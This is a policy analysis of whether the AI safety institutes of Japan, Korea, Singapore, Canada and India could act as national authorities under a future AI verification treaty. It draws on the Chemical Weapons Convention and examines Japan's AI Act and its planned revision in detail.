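# Japanese, Korean, Singaporean, Canadian and Indian AI institutes as potential treaty authorities

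## What a treaty national authority does, and the five countries' AI bodies

A national authority is the body a state names to deal with a treaty's organisation and carry out the treaty's duties at home. Treaties that cover private industry depend on these bodies because an international organisation has no power of its own over a company in Osaka or Bengaluru. It cannot fine the company for hiding a plant, and its inspectors cannot enter the site unless the country's law allows it. The member state makes that law, and the national authority applies it.

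An international agreement on advanced AI would face the same difficulty if it limited or monitored the training of large models, since private companies do most of that training. No such agreement is in force, but several governments, including those of Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada and India, have founded institutes to study and test AI systems. Could these institutes collect reports from companies, admit foreign inspectors and enforce the rules at home? The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what that work involves.

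### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works inside a country

The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members comply. Many chemicals that could be used in weapons are also used in inks, pesticides and plastics, so the OPCW checks ordinary factories too. The OPCW says national measures matter a great deal because verification is intrusive and covers private firms as well as government sites.

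Under Article VII(4), each party must "designate or establish" a national authority as "the national focal point for effective liaison with the Organisation" and with other parties. The Convention leaves the design of that body to the state, which may give the task to an existing department or create a new agency. Most states have formed a committee of several ministries, usually chaired by the foreign ministry, according to the OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template for national rules. A country with little chemical industry may need only one or two officials inside a ministry, while one with a large industry may need a separate agency.

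Some governments have divided the job. In France, the foreign minister is the national authority and sends the country's reports to The Hague, but the industry minister compiles the data from civilian plants. Portugal placed the authority's secretariat in a scientific research institute, which gives technical support to the foreign ministry. The Portuguese case suggests that a research body can have a role in such a system if it works with a ministry.

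The main product of this work is the declaration, a report of specified activities or sites that a company makes to its government and the government passes to the treaty organisation. For example, thiodiglycol is an ingredient of inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. Under the Convention's Verification Annex, a country must declare any site that makes more than one tonne of it in a year. The company reports its output to the national authority, which checks the figures against other records for discrepancies before it submits anything. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) recommends this check and a rule that plants keep the records behind their figures. The national declaration of the past year's activity is due in The Hague within 90 days of the year's end.

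If the site's output is large enough, the OPCW may then choose it for a routine inspection, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. The state gets at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the plant. The authority alerts the company and provides an escort of national officials, who meet the international inspectors, bring them to the site and stay with them. The inspectors compare the plant's equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs that anyone has made more dangerous chemicals there or diverted the declared ones. At the end of the visit, they go over their preliminary findings with the escort and the plant's staff. The state can attach comments to the final report before it reaches the OPCW's director-general.

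Nearly every step in this sequence rests on a legal duty. Companies must hand over production figures and admit inspectors, even if they would rather not. The authority therefore needs a legal right to demand information and entry, backed by a penalty for refusal. It also needs staff who can keep the work up year after year. An Indian legal text on the Convention, reproduced on the online legal database Indian Kanoon, describes data collection "on continuous and time bound basis" from industrial units all over the country. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes two levels of control over these plants, with the state running the reporting rules and the OPCW carrying out inspections.

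An AI agreement could work the same way. A company might declare a data centre, or a training run above a training compute threshold (the number of calculations used in training above which a model falls under a rule). Inspectors might then compare the company's records of computer use with its declaration. These are still proposals, but the domestic work would be familiar to an official who has handled chemical declarations.

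### The AI bodies of the five countries

Japan founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024 and placed its secretariat in IPA, a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The institute says its job is to support the government by studying AI safety, examining evaluation methods and preparing standards, and to act as a hub for the work of companies and universities (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

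Korea opened its AI Safety Institute (the Korean AISI) in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The government set it up to study the risks of advanced AI and develop tests for them. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) enforces Korea's AI Basic Act.

Singapore has two AI bodies that outsiders easily confuse. The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, which launched it in June 2023 to work with companies on open-source tools for testing AI. In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and asked it to work on the science of testing and safe design. The institute publishes as Singapore's member of the international network of such institutes.

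Canada launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (the Canadian institute) in November 2024, within the federal department responsible for innovation and industry. Its purpose is to advance the science of AI safety, so that the government understands the risks of advanced systems and has ways to reduce them.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. MeitY planned it as a hub with universities and other research organisations as partners, and tasked it with developing safety research and tools suited to Indian data and languages.

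All five institutes, like the AI Verify Foundation, began as research or testing bodies. None was created to take compulsory reports from companies or to receive foreign inspectors. The example of Portugal's chemical weapons secretariat suggests that this does not rule them out, but the legal power to compel would have to come from a new law or from a related ministry or regulator.

### The international network of institutes

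All five countries except India already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They started it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator. The new name was meant to reflect a stronger focus on the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

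India is missing from both the list that J-AISI gave in July 2026 and *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of the network's meeting in Seoul that summer. But India still has some contact with the network. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026), which houses the American member, expected the network's discussions to continue at the AI Impact Summit that India was about to host.

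The network's members test models together and compare methods. In the first joint exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, and compared their results. In Seoul the network completed its first guidance on best practice, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable between laboratories, draw out the most a model can do, and log and debug the tests. The guidance is intended for outside organisations that test a developer's models. The Singapore institute added a paper on testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them.

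Joint testing of this sort is useful, but treaty verification would require more. The testers start with a model they already have, because it is public or the developer has agreed to share it, and measure what it can do. A treaty inspector would start with a company's declaration and check whether it is true and complete. The hardest part would be finding what the company left out, such as a training run it never reported, and benchmark tests cannot detect a model that nobody has submitted for testing. A country's membership of the network also does not oblige a company to hand over a model or a government to admit another country's officials.

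The two activities also require staff to handle information differently. According to the UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute argued in a paper for the network that evaluators should be as transparent as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as test data on chemical or biological hazards. A national authority has to protect the data companies give it, because a declaration may contain trade secrets. Staff who move from one job to the other would have to learn new habits.

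The network could still help a future agreement. States would have less to dispute about on-site model inspections if their own institutes had already agreed on the test method. Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada would bring some experience to that discussion, whereas India would have to catch up or join the network.

### What treaty law on AI requires today

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is the closest thing to treaty law in this field. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, when the Council of Europe (2025) called it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's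 treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, did not list Korea, Singapore or India as signatories. Because these three countries took no part in the drafting, they could join only after the convention is in force, and only if invited with the consent of every party.

The convention was not in force at that date. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the database lists no other ratification. The Union is not a member state of the Council, so three member states must still ratify. Even if four suitable ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

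Article 26 of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) would oblige Canada and Japan, like any other party, to set up or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance. The mechanism must work independently and impartially, with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". This is a stricter requirement on independence than that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a committee of ministries can satisfy. In other respects the convention requires much less. Each party reports on its government's own measures to a conference of the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention has no equivalent of the declarations made by chemical plants, and no international inspectors for a national body to escort.

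The convention is also limited in scope. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion would cover much of the activity that parties to an agreement on frontier AI would most want to observe, since a large training run takes place before anyone can use the model. A party may either apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the European Union have chosen direct application, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The database records no choice by Canada or Japan, which can wait until they ratify to decide.

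A government could therefore meet its duties under this convention with a body that never visits data centres. Ratification would give Canada or Japan an independent overseer for AI and human rights, which might be worth having, but not a national authority like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Talks between governments

None of the official announcements of autumn 2026 opens a negotiation over AI inspections. The most prominent talks involve the United States and China and do not include the five countries. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments agreed in late September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, on a dialogue that would meet by November. In statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026) in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, both governments promised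 to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither of the quoted passages mentions declarations, inspections or limits on training.

The sides did not settle on a common name. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue". On 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The report gives little detail about what the officials discussed.

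Pressure for something stronger comes mainly from outside these talks. At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for pacing and coordination in AI development. Writing in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions to follow. In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states could constrain frontier AI development in ways that others can verify and audit. No government has put their proposal forward as a treaty text.

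*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for keeping the US–China talks small, as a non-negotiated exchange of technical practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, with senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation. It advises against a deal in the style of arms control. If the two governments take that advice, the institutes in Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore, Ottawa and New Delhi may find plenty of demand for their testing skills, but they will have no treaty declarations to collect.

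## How to test whether an existing body could do the job

If governments agreed on declarations and inspections for AI, each would have to decide which of its existing bodies could do the work. Governments have already made this choice for chemicals, with help from the OPCW. Its model decree covers the national authority itself, and two other OPCW documents cover the law behind it. *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation* is a checklist for legislators. The *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) contains sample clauses, which the OPCW offers as illustrations rather than as a model law. Most of the requirements in these documents would also apply to AI.

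### What the OPCW asks of national law

The checklist lets a government name the authority by regulation. In the kit's version, the regulation also gives the authority its powers and budget, and the government may assign particular duties, such as inspecting facilities, to other bodies. For companies, the checklist calls for legislation, which "shall require mandatory reporting" and must give inspectors access to their facilities. A minister can therefore choose a national authority fairly quickly, but in most countries parliament has to act before that authority can demand anything from companies.

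The kit's declaration clauses require companies to report past, present and planned activities. A company that fails to report, or reports falsely, commits an offence. The government may also send a notice to anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant information, so officials can question a company's suppliers and customers when its figures look wrong.

The OPCW kit has an entry procedure that avoids both forced entry and long delay. The government notifies the company of the inspection, and the law presumes consent unless the company objects by a deadline. If it objects, the national authority applies to a court for a warrant. The court must grant the warrant if the treaty's conditions for an inspection are met, and an appeal does not stop the visit. A company commits an offence if it obstructs inspectors who hold a warrant, but not if it only withholds consent.

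In *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation*, Tanzman and Kellman (2000) assembled a prototype statute from laws that states had already passed. Its warrant clause, taken from Canada's law, is similar. Until an inspection is over, another clause, taken from British law, bars any court case that would delay it. Neither text requires officials to show that the company has done anything wrong, which makes routine inspection possible.

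Escorts make sure that the foreign inspectors keep to the treaty's rules and that the company cooperates. The law also has to protect what the company reveals. Under the kit, a company can mark its information as confidential, and officials may then disclose it without consent only to carry out the treaty, enforce the law or deal with a public safety emergency. An official who breaks this rule can go to prison.

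After almost three decades, many governments have not finished this legal work. In August 2025, the OPCW (2025) counted 130 of the 193 parties as having laws that covered all of what it calls the initial measures. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had either passed no law or sent in no information. A government's signature on an AI agreement would therefore be weak evidence that its national authority could act.

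### The same duties in AI terms

For AI, the equivalent duties have to come from proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of AI chip locations. Six allow challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where another country suspects a violation, and five require reports on the use of computing power. The proposals differ on how much AI development to permit, but they would give a national authority much the same work.

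**Reports of training runs.** One of the most detailed texts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Governments would have to report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts, and include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. These limits are very low. By mid-2025, developers had already exceeded the upper one with dozens of models. A less restrictive agreement would set the training compute threshold higher, but companies would still have to report before training begins, when only they know what they are planning.

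Few countries have a legal definition that could support a duty to file declarations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the European Union and Korea combine a definition of general-purpose models with a numerical threshold. Most of the others rely on a written description of the technology. A description may be enough for a code of conduct, but a company needs a number to know whether it must file.

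**Registers of data centres and chips.** Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second under the draft's assumptions, so they need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster small enough to go unregistered could not complete a banned run in any useful time.

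An earlier paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), suggested a higher threshold. Countries would license data centres with more than about 1,000 chips, and operators would account for the chips they bought and report customers training frontier models.

Data centre operators matter because many developers rent their computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which takes the OPCW as its model, would have cloud companies keep usage logs linked to each customer's verified identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes auditing how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer and checking whether the customer's declared use fits its line of business. Its main purpose is to help enforce US export controls, but it suggests the same methods could later support an AI agreement.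 It rates the audits as relatively invasive, so cloud companies are unlikely to accept them unless the law requires them to.

**Site visits.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", though it needs a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Some proposals would eventually replace much of this labour with security features in the chips or sensors attached to them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could get around such devices until researchers have made substantial progress. Until then, physical access can often replace the missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

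Giving inspectors more access also increases the risk to trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would therefore limit inspections to the largest clusters. Inspectors might check only a few randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. A national authority would need people who understand data centres well enough to negotiate such limits and notice when a company is using them to hide something.

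**Model tests.** *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that AI safety institutes, or other public bodies, test models above the threshold during development, with partial or full access to the models' internal workings. This duty is the closest to what the five countries' institutes already do.

Some of this work needs legal force and some needs only technical skill. A government needs legal force to obtain reports, keep a register complete, enter a site, punish false statements and protect the secrets it collects. Whistleblower schemes need little new technology, but they do need legal force, because an employee would be rash to rely on one that gives no legal protection against dismissal. Once officials have data and access, technical skill is enough to check an estimate of computation, read a cluster's logs or test a model. Escorts need both, because they represent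 the state and must understand what the inspectors are doing.

### Six criteria and their pass marks

Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had put the agreed standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Both questions also help in judging an existing body, and the duties above make them more specific. The pass marks below are judgments, since no AI agreement has set its own.

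| Criterion | Pass mark | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute in force, or a decree made under one, gives a named body duties over AI companies | A policy paper, a cabinet decision or a budget line |
| Power to compel | The body can order developers and data centre operators to report regularly, with a penalty for refusal or false answers | Voluntary reports, or orders only after an incident |
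| Power of entry without suspicion | The country's own officials can enter a site for a routine check, with a court order or penalty if the company refuses | Entry only when officials suspect a breach |
| Qualified staff | Permanent staff can check declarations, escort a visit at two days' notice and call on model testers | A team of researchers on short contracts, or officials with no technical support |
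| Independence | No company under the body's supervision has a vote in it, funds it voluntarily or approves its findings | Company votes on its board, or reliance on company sponsorship |
| Reach | The duties cover every large data centre in the country, whoever owns it, and local developers that train abroad | Rules only for AI products sold to local users |

The first criterion separates a decree made under a statute from a policy paper because officials can enforce the decree. A company that ignores a policy paper breaks no law, even if the paper describes an institute's mission in detail and the institute does excellent work under it.

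Regular reporting requires more than the power to investigate. Many regulators can demand documents during an investigation, but a treaty authority would need the same information from every company above the threshold on a fixed schedule, including companies that nobody suspects. An investigation power is still useful, because legislators can extend an existing power more easily than they can create a new one.

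The entry criterion is whether a country's own officials can enter company premises without first suspecting a violation. It does not require a law admitting foreign AI inspectors, because probably no country has one before a treaty requires it, and every candidate would fail. If domestic officials already have this right of entry, parliament would only need to let them bring foreign inspectors. If they don't, parliament would also have to create the right, and companies would have more to object to.

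No fixed number of staff makes sense, because the work depends on how many companies and data centres exceed the threshold. A country with two large sites might manage with a small team, but that team would still have to meet the agreement's deadlines. If an AI agreement copied the 48 hours' notice of the Chemical Weapons Convention, escorts would have to be on call all year. If it copied the 90-day updates in the draft by Scher and colleagues, someone would have to check a new register four times a year. A research institute that assembles a team for each project would struggle to meet these deadlines, even if its researchers were very good.

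It is easy to overlook where a body's legal powers apply, and to whom. A Japanese or Indian company can train a model in a rented data centre abroad, and a foreign developer can rent one in Singapore. Rules that apply when a company offers an AI product to local users may not cover either case, because training happens before the product is offered and possibly in another country. The OPCW checklist partly addresses this problem by requiring criminal penalties to apply to a country's nationals overseas. For AI, the law would also have to cover companies, as well as data centre operators that develop no models of their own.

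A single body does not have to meet every criterion. A ministry may have the powers and an institute the skills, provided that the law lets them work together. But a strong result on one criterion cannot make up for a failure on another. For example, even excellent testers would be of little use to a treaty if companies could refuse them access.

### Independence from the government and from companies

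The test should not require a national authority to be independent of its own government, because its officials cannot be expected to be neutral between that government and the OPCW. Under the OPCW kit, the head of the escort team represents the state in its dealings with the inspectors. The OPCW's model decree also has the authority's board help draft the country's positions for OPCW meetings.

A national authority will not stop its own government from cheating. In July 2025 the OPCW (2025) said it had "no doubt" that Syria's previous authorities had continuously tried to mislead it about the extent of their chemical weapons programme. The OPCW's own teams were still visiting suspected sites and taking samples that year.

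Scher and colleagues accept that a country might likewise deliberately undermine its own search for AI chips, so their draft also relies on challenge inspections and foreign intelligence. It also requires on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve every training run above the lower threshold. On this argument, impartiality has to come from the international inspectors, so an institute inside a ministry is as acceptable as any other state body.

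The argument is sound for governments, but it leaves out companies. A national authority handles every declaration before an inspector sees it. Its officials decide whether to accept a company's claim that two related training runs are separate and therefore each below the threshold. They also decide whether to question a data centre operator that has bought more chips than its register lists. If friendly officials let a company leave a site out of its declaration, even impartial inspectors cannot choose that site for a routine visit.

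The inspectors could probably find the largest data centres in some other way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips, in a search limited to large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a site of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just under four months.

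A data centre near the limit of satellite detection could matter a great deal under an agreement with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To find data centres too small for satellites to detect, inspectors would depend more on sales records, building permits and employees who come forward. The national authority is in the best position to collect this evidence, so it matters whether its officials want to find these sites.

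The chemical weapons precedents allow industry representatives to serve on national authorities. The OPCW's model decree suggests board seats for the chamber of commerce and the chemical industry association. South Africa's authority, according to Tanzman and Kellman, included representatives of the chemical, biological, space and nuclear industries. This makes sense because companies know their own plants and can warn officials about rules that will not work.

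AI is a harder case than chemicals because there are fewer companies. A chemical industry association's delegate can speak for hundreds of firms without working for the one under review, but a country with two or three AI developers above the threshold may have no such person. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists capture by industry among the risks that any AI governance institution would have to address. To pass, a national authority may therefore take advice from companies but may not give them a vote on its decisions.

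Funding can also give companies influence over the body. The model decree provides for three sources of income: the state budget, fees set by law, and grants from international organisations. A fee that every company must pay gives none of them much influence. Voluntary sponsorship gives a company more, because the company can withdraw the money if the body asks an unwelcome question.

There is also a case for giving national bodies more of the work, which would make their independence from companies more important. Trager and colleagues wanted domestic regulators, rather than an international organisation, to deal directly with AI developers, partly because governments would worry about foreign inspectors learning their companies' secrets. This might make an agreement easier to sign, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice a weak declaration. The organisation certifying a country would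 have to examine its regulator's conduct as well as its statutes, because rejecting a large company's filing is better evidence of independence than a founding charter.

### Testing skill, legal authority and borrowed powers

An AI safety institute can look more ready for treaty work than it is, because its most visible achievements are technical. Publishing evaluations, finding flaws in models and sending experts to international meetings do not show that it could regulate the companies whose models it tests. A developer that lets an institute test its model has not accepted a duty to do so again, and the institute may have no remedy if the developer later refuses.

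Even *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which gives these institutes a large role, separates their technical work from the job of a national authority. The institutes would set the compute threshold, test the models and judge whether the risk is acceptable. Cloud companies would report their customers' use of computing power to "a designated authority", and the states would bear ultimate responsibility for enforcement. If an institute found a model too dangerous, the government would have to make the developer pause. An institute could therefore be able to fill the technical role in such a treaty but unable to serve as the national authority.

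The opposite mistake is to credit an institute with the powers of the ministry above it. Even a strong statute gives powers to the bodies and officials it names, and an institute does not gain them by sitting in the ministry's building or depending on its budget. If an institute's researcher arrives at a data centre without lawful authority, the operator can turn the researcher away. The researcher may also have no right to read the declarations that companies have sent to the ministry in confidence.

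For chemical weapons, Finland combines a ministry's legal authority with an institute's expertise. Under the Finnish law that Tanzman and Kellman used for their prototype, the foreign ministry is the highest authority and may assign inspection tasks to the Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is a form of entrustment, in which a ministry lawfully transfers tasks to another body that acts on its behalf. The ministry remains responsible. Britain needs no such transfer because it keeps the work inside a ministry. According to the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the UK's national authority sits in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and handles declarations, inspections and licensing. The government must report to Parliament on the Act's operation every year.

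An AI institute therefore needs more than a powerful parent ministry. The law must allow the ministry to entrust the particular task to the institute, since permission to commission research may not extend to inspections. The ministry must also have done so in a form that a company's lawyers would have to accept. Until it has, only the ministry holds the powers, though the institute can give it technical advice.

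## Japan: the AI Safety Institute and the planned change to the AI Act

Japanese officials cannot yet make an AI company file a report or open its premises. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would change part of this by making reports compulsory, backing orders with penalties and giving J-AISI a larger role. J-AISI is small, and in April 2026 the government judged that the institute could not evaluate AI models on its own.

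### J-AISI's place in the government

In December 2023, Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the creation of J-AISI. The government set it up two months later, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) draft plan for strengthening the institute. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the foreign and defence ministries and the police. Four public research bodies and IPA, the public organisation that houses the secretariat, also take part. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews government policy on AI safety, and J-AISI's director chairs a committee that assesses the institute's projects.

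Most national authorities for chemical weapons are also committees of several ministries, so this structure would suit a treaty role reasonably well. The weakness is J-AISI's legal basis. The government's 2024 innovation strategy names it as Japan's central institution for AI safety, but a strategy does not impose duties on companies.

J-AISI also appears to have no legal personality of its own. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the government's AI strategy panel, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回） 議事概要* (2025), list its director under IPA. IPA has legal personality because it is an incorporated administrative agency, a public corporation that does government work under its own statute. A ministry that wanted to give J-AISI treaty tasks would therefore probably have to entrust them to IPA.

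IPA's statute might not currently allow it to inspect private companies. The Cabinet Office said in its plan that it could join the economy ministry and the Digital Agency in supervising J-AISI's work only if parliament changed the law. If adding a supervisor takes legislation, giving IPA the power to inspect companies very likely does too. Japan has passed such laws for its chemical and nuclear inspection bodies, but not for AI.

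### What Article 16 allows today

Parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025. It came fully into force on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The Act's main purpose is to promote AI. Officials explained in a Cabinet Office briefing for the strategy panel, *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were worried about the technology. The Act set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, and called for a national AI plan.

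For companies, the Act follows the advice in an earlier interim report by the AI Strategy Council and its study group (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会). They proposed that the state should study AI, gather information and give companies guidance, and that the government should keep considering whether later risks would need further rules.

Article 16 puts this approach into law. The state gathers information on trends in AI development and use, and analyses cases in which someone has infringed people's rights or interests by developing or using AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way. Based on its findings, it can give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Article 7 calls for businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Neither article carries a penalty, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*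 (2026).

An official could cite Article 16 when asking a developer in Tokyo how much computing power it had used for its latest model, but the developer could decline to answer without breaking any enforceable rule. The phrase "other necessary measures" is broadly worded but does not create a penalty.

Some companies have declined to cooperate. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office convened a seven-person working group, chaired by the University of Tokyo law professor George Shishido, to review the law. The group reported that some businesses had not cooperated with a study the state carried out under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). It named neither the businesses nor the study. The refusals may have come from frontier developers or from small firms with little to hide, so they are weak evidence of how any particular company would treat a treaty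 inspector. But they do show that a study with no penalty behind it can leave gaps, which a treaty authority could not accept in its declarations.

Members of the working group had raised other problems at their first meeting, on 28 October. One pointed out that the analysis of cases under Article 16 starts from an infringement that has already happened, and asked whether officials could demand reports when there was only a risk of one. Another observed that Japan's industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, so nothing governs the development and testing of a model. A treaty on training would have to fill this gap.

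Japan has some experience of voluntary reporting. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023 during Japan's presidency, developers of advanced AI can answer a questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. By March 2026, 25 organisations had responded, nine of them Japanese companies, according to J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). These companies have practice in describing their safety work to an outside body, but a company with something to conceal can choose not to respond.

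### The five items in the November outline

On 11 November the working group discussed a draft with four elements: a safety duty, reports to the state, a power to make recommendations, and a power to issue orders, with penalties for disobeying them. A week later it circulated an outline that divided the reports into two types and gave J-AISI a larger role. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill that the government wants to finish early and submit to the Diet, Japan's parliament, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026).

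The 18 November outline would require providers of high-performance AI services to take measures against only two kinds of danger, which are misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption. The working group wanted existing laws and guidelines to cover everything else.

IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a later Chinese report based on the Japanese news agency Kyodo, gives examples of what companies would have to do. Their models would have to refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the companies would have to stop an AI from breaking into another company's servers. These duties concern how a model behaves in use, and would not limit the size of a training run or require a company to announce one.

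Companies would have to report serious harm to the state, which could also demand reports from them. The power to demand reports matters more for a treaty. The working group said it was needed to collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur. Officials could therefore demand reports before an accident, which it is doubtful they could do under Article 16. But the outline sets no fixed schedule for reports, and it is unclear whether officials could use the power on a company that gives no cause for concern.

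Without regular reports, the planned change would still fall short of a pass on the power to compel. But it would be a good foundation, because Parliament would only have to add a timetable and a list of required facts to a power officials already had.

If the government thought a company's safety measures were inadequate, it would first recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, the government could order it to comply, and only a company that still refused would face a penalty. An earlier IT之家 report, *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), described the aim as dealing with malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem.

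These steps are sensible for a safety measure that experts may dispute, but they would be too slow for a treaty. If inspectors were due in two days and a company refused to let them in, an official would not have time to recommend, wait, order and wait again. A law implementing the treaty would need a faster procedure for access, such as the court warrant in the OPCW's sample clauses.

The working group chose what it called "indirect" penalties. A company would commit an offence by defying the government, for example by refusing to report or disobeying an order, but not by developing a dangerous model or neglecting its safety measures. The group saw no reason to abandon Japan's policy of promoting AI research and use, and indirect penalties let the government keep that policy while gaining some authority over uncooperative companies.

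A treaty authority could work with indirect penalties, since it mainly needs companies to answer truthfully. Those penalties would not be enough for an agreement that banned some training runs. If a company completed a forbidden run and then reported it honestly, the government could not penalize the run itself under a law that punished only defiance.

The outline lists **a larger role for J-AISI** among the matters to be settled by law, but the working group did not define the role. Even a short clause would give J-AISI a place in a statute, which it now lacks. The clause would determine what the institute could do for a treaty. With a right to assess models that companies must submit, it would be a strong technical partner for a ministry, but a general duty to advise the government would add little to its present role.

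The outline also left open the size of the penalties, the performance level that would bring a model under the law, and when the government would submit the bill. The accounts of both outlines give the new powers to "the state" or "the government" without naming a minister. The choice of minister matters for entrustment because the Cabinet Office, if it received the powers, would want help from an institute that other ministries supervise.

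### Whether officials could enter a company's premises

There is little evidence that the planned change would give authorities the power to enter company premises. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, reported that the 27 November outline would let authorities inspect companies on site if their safeguards were lacking. Neither Jiji Press nor the Chinese report based on Kyodo mentions inspections, and the five items of 18 November do not include them.

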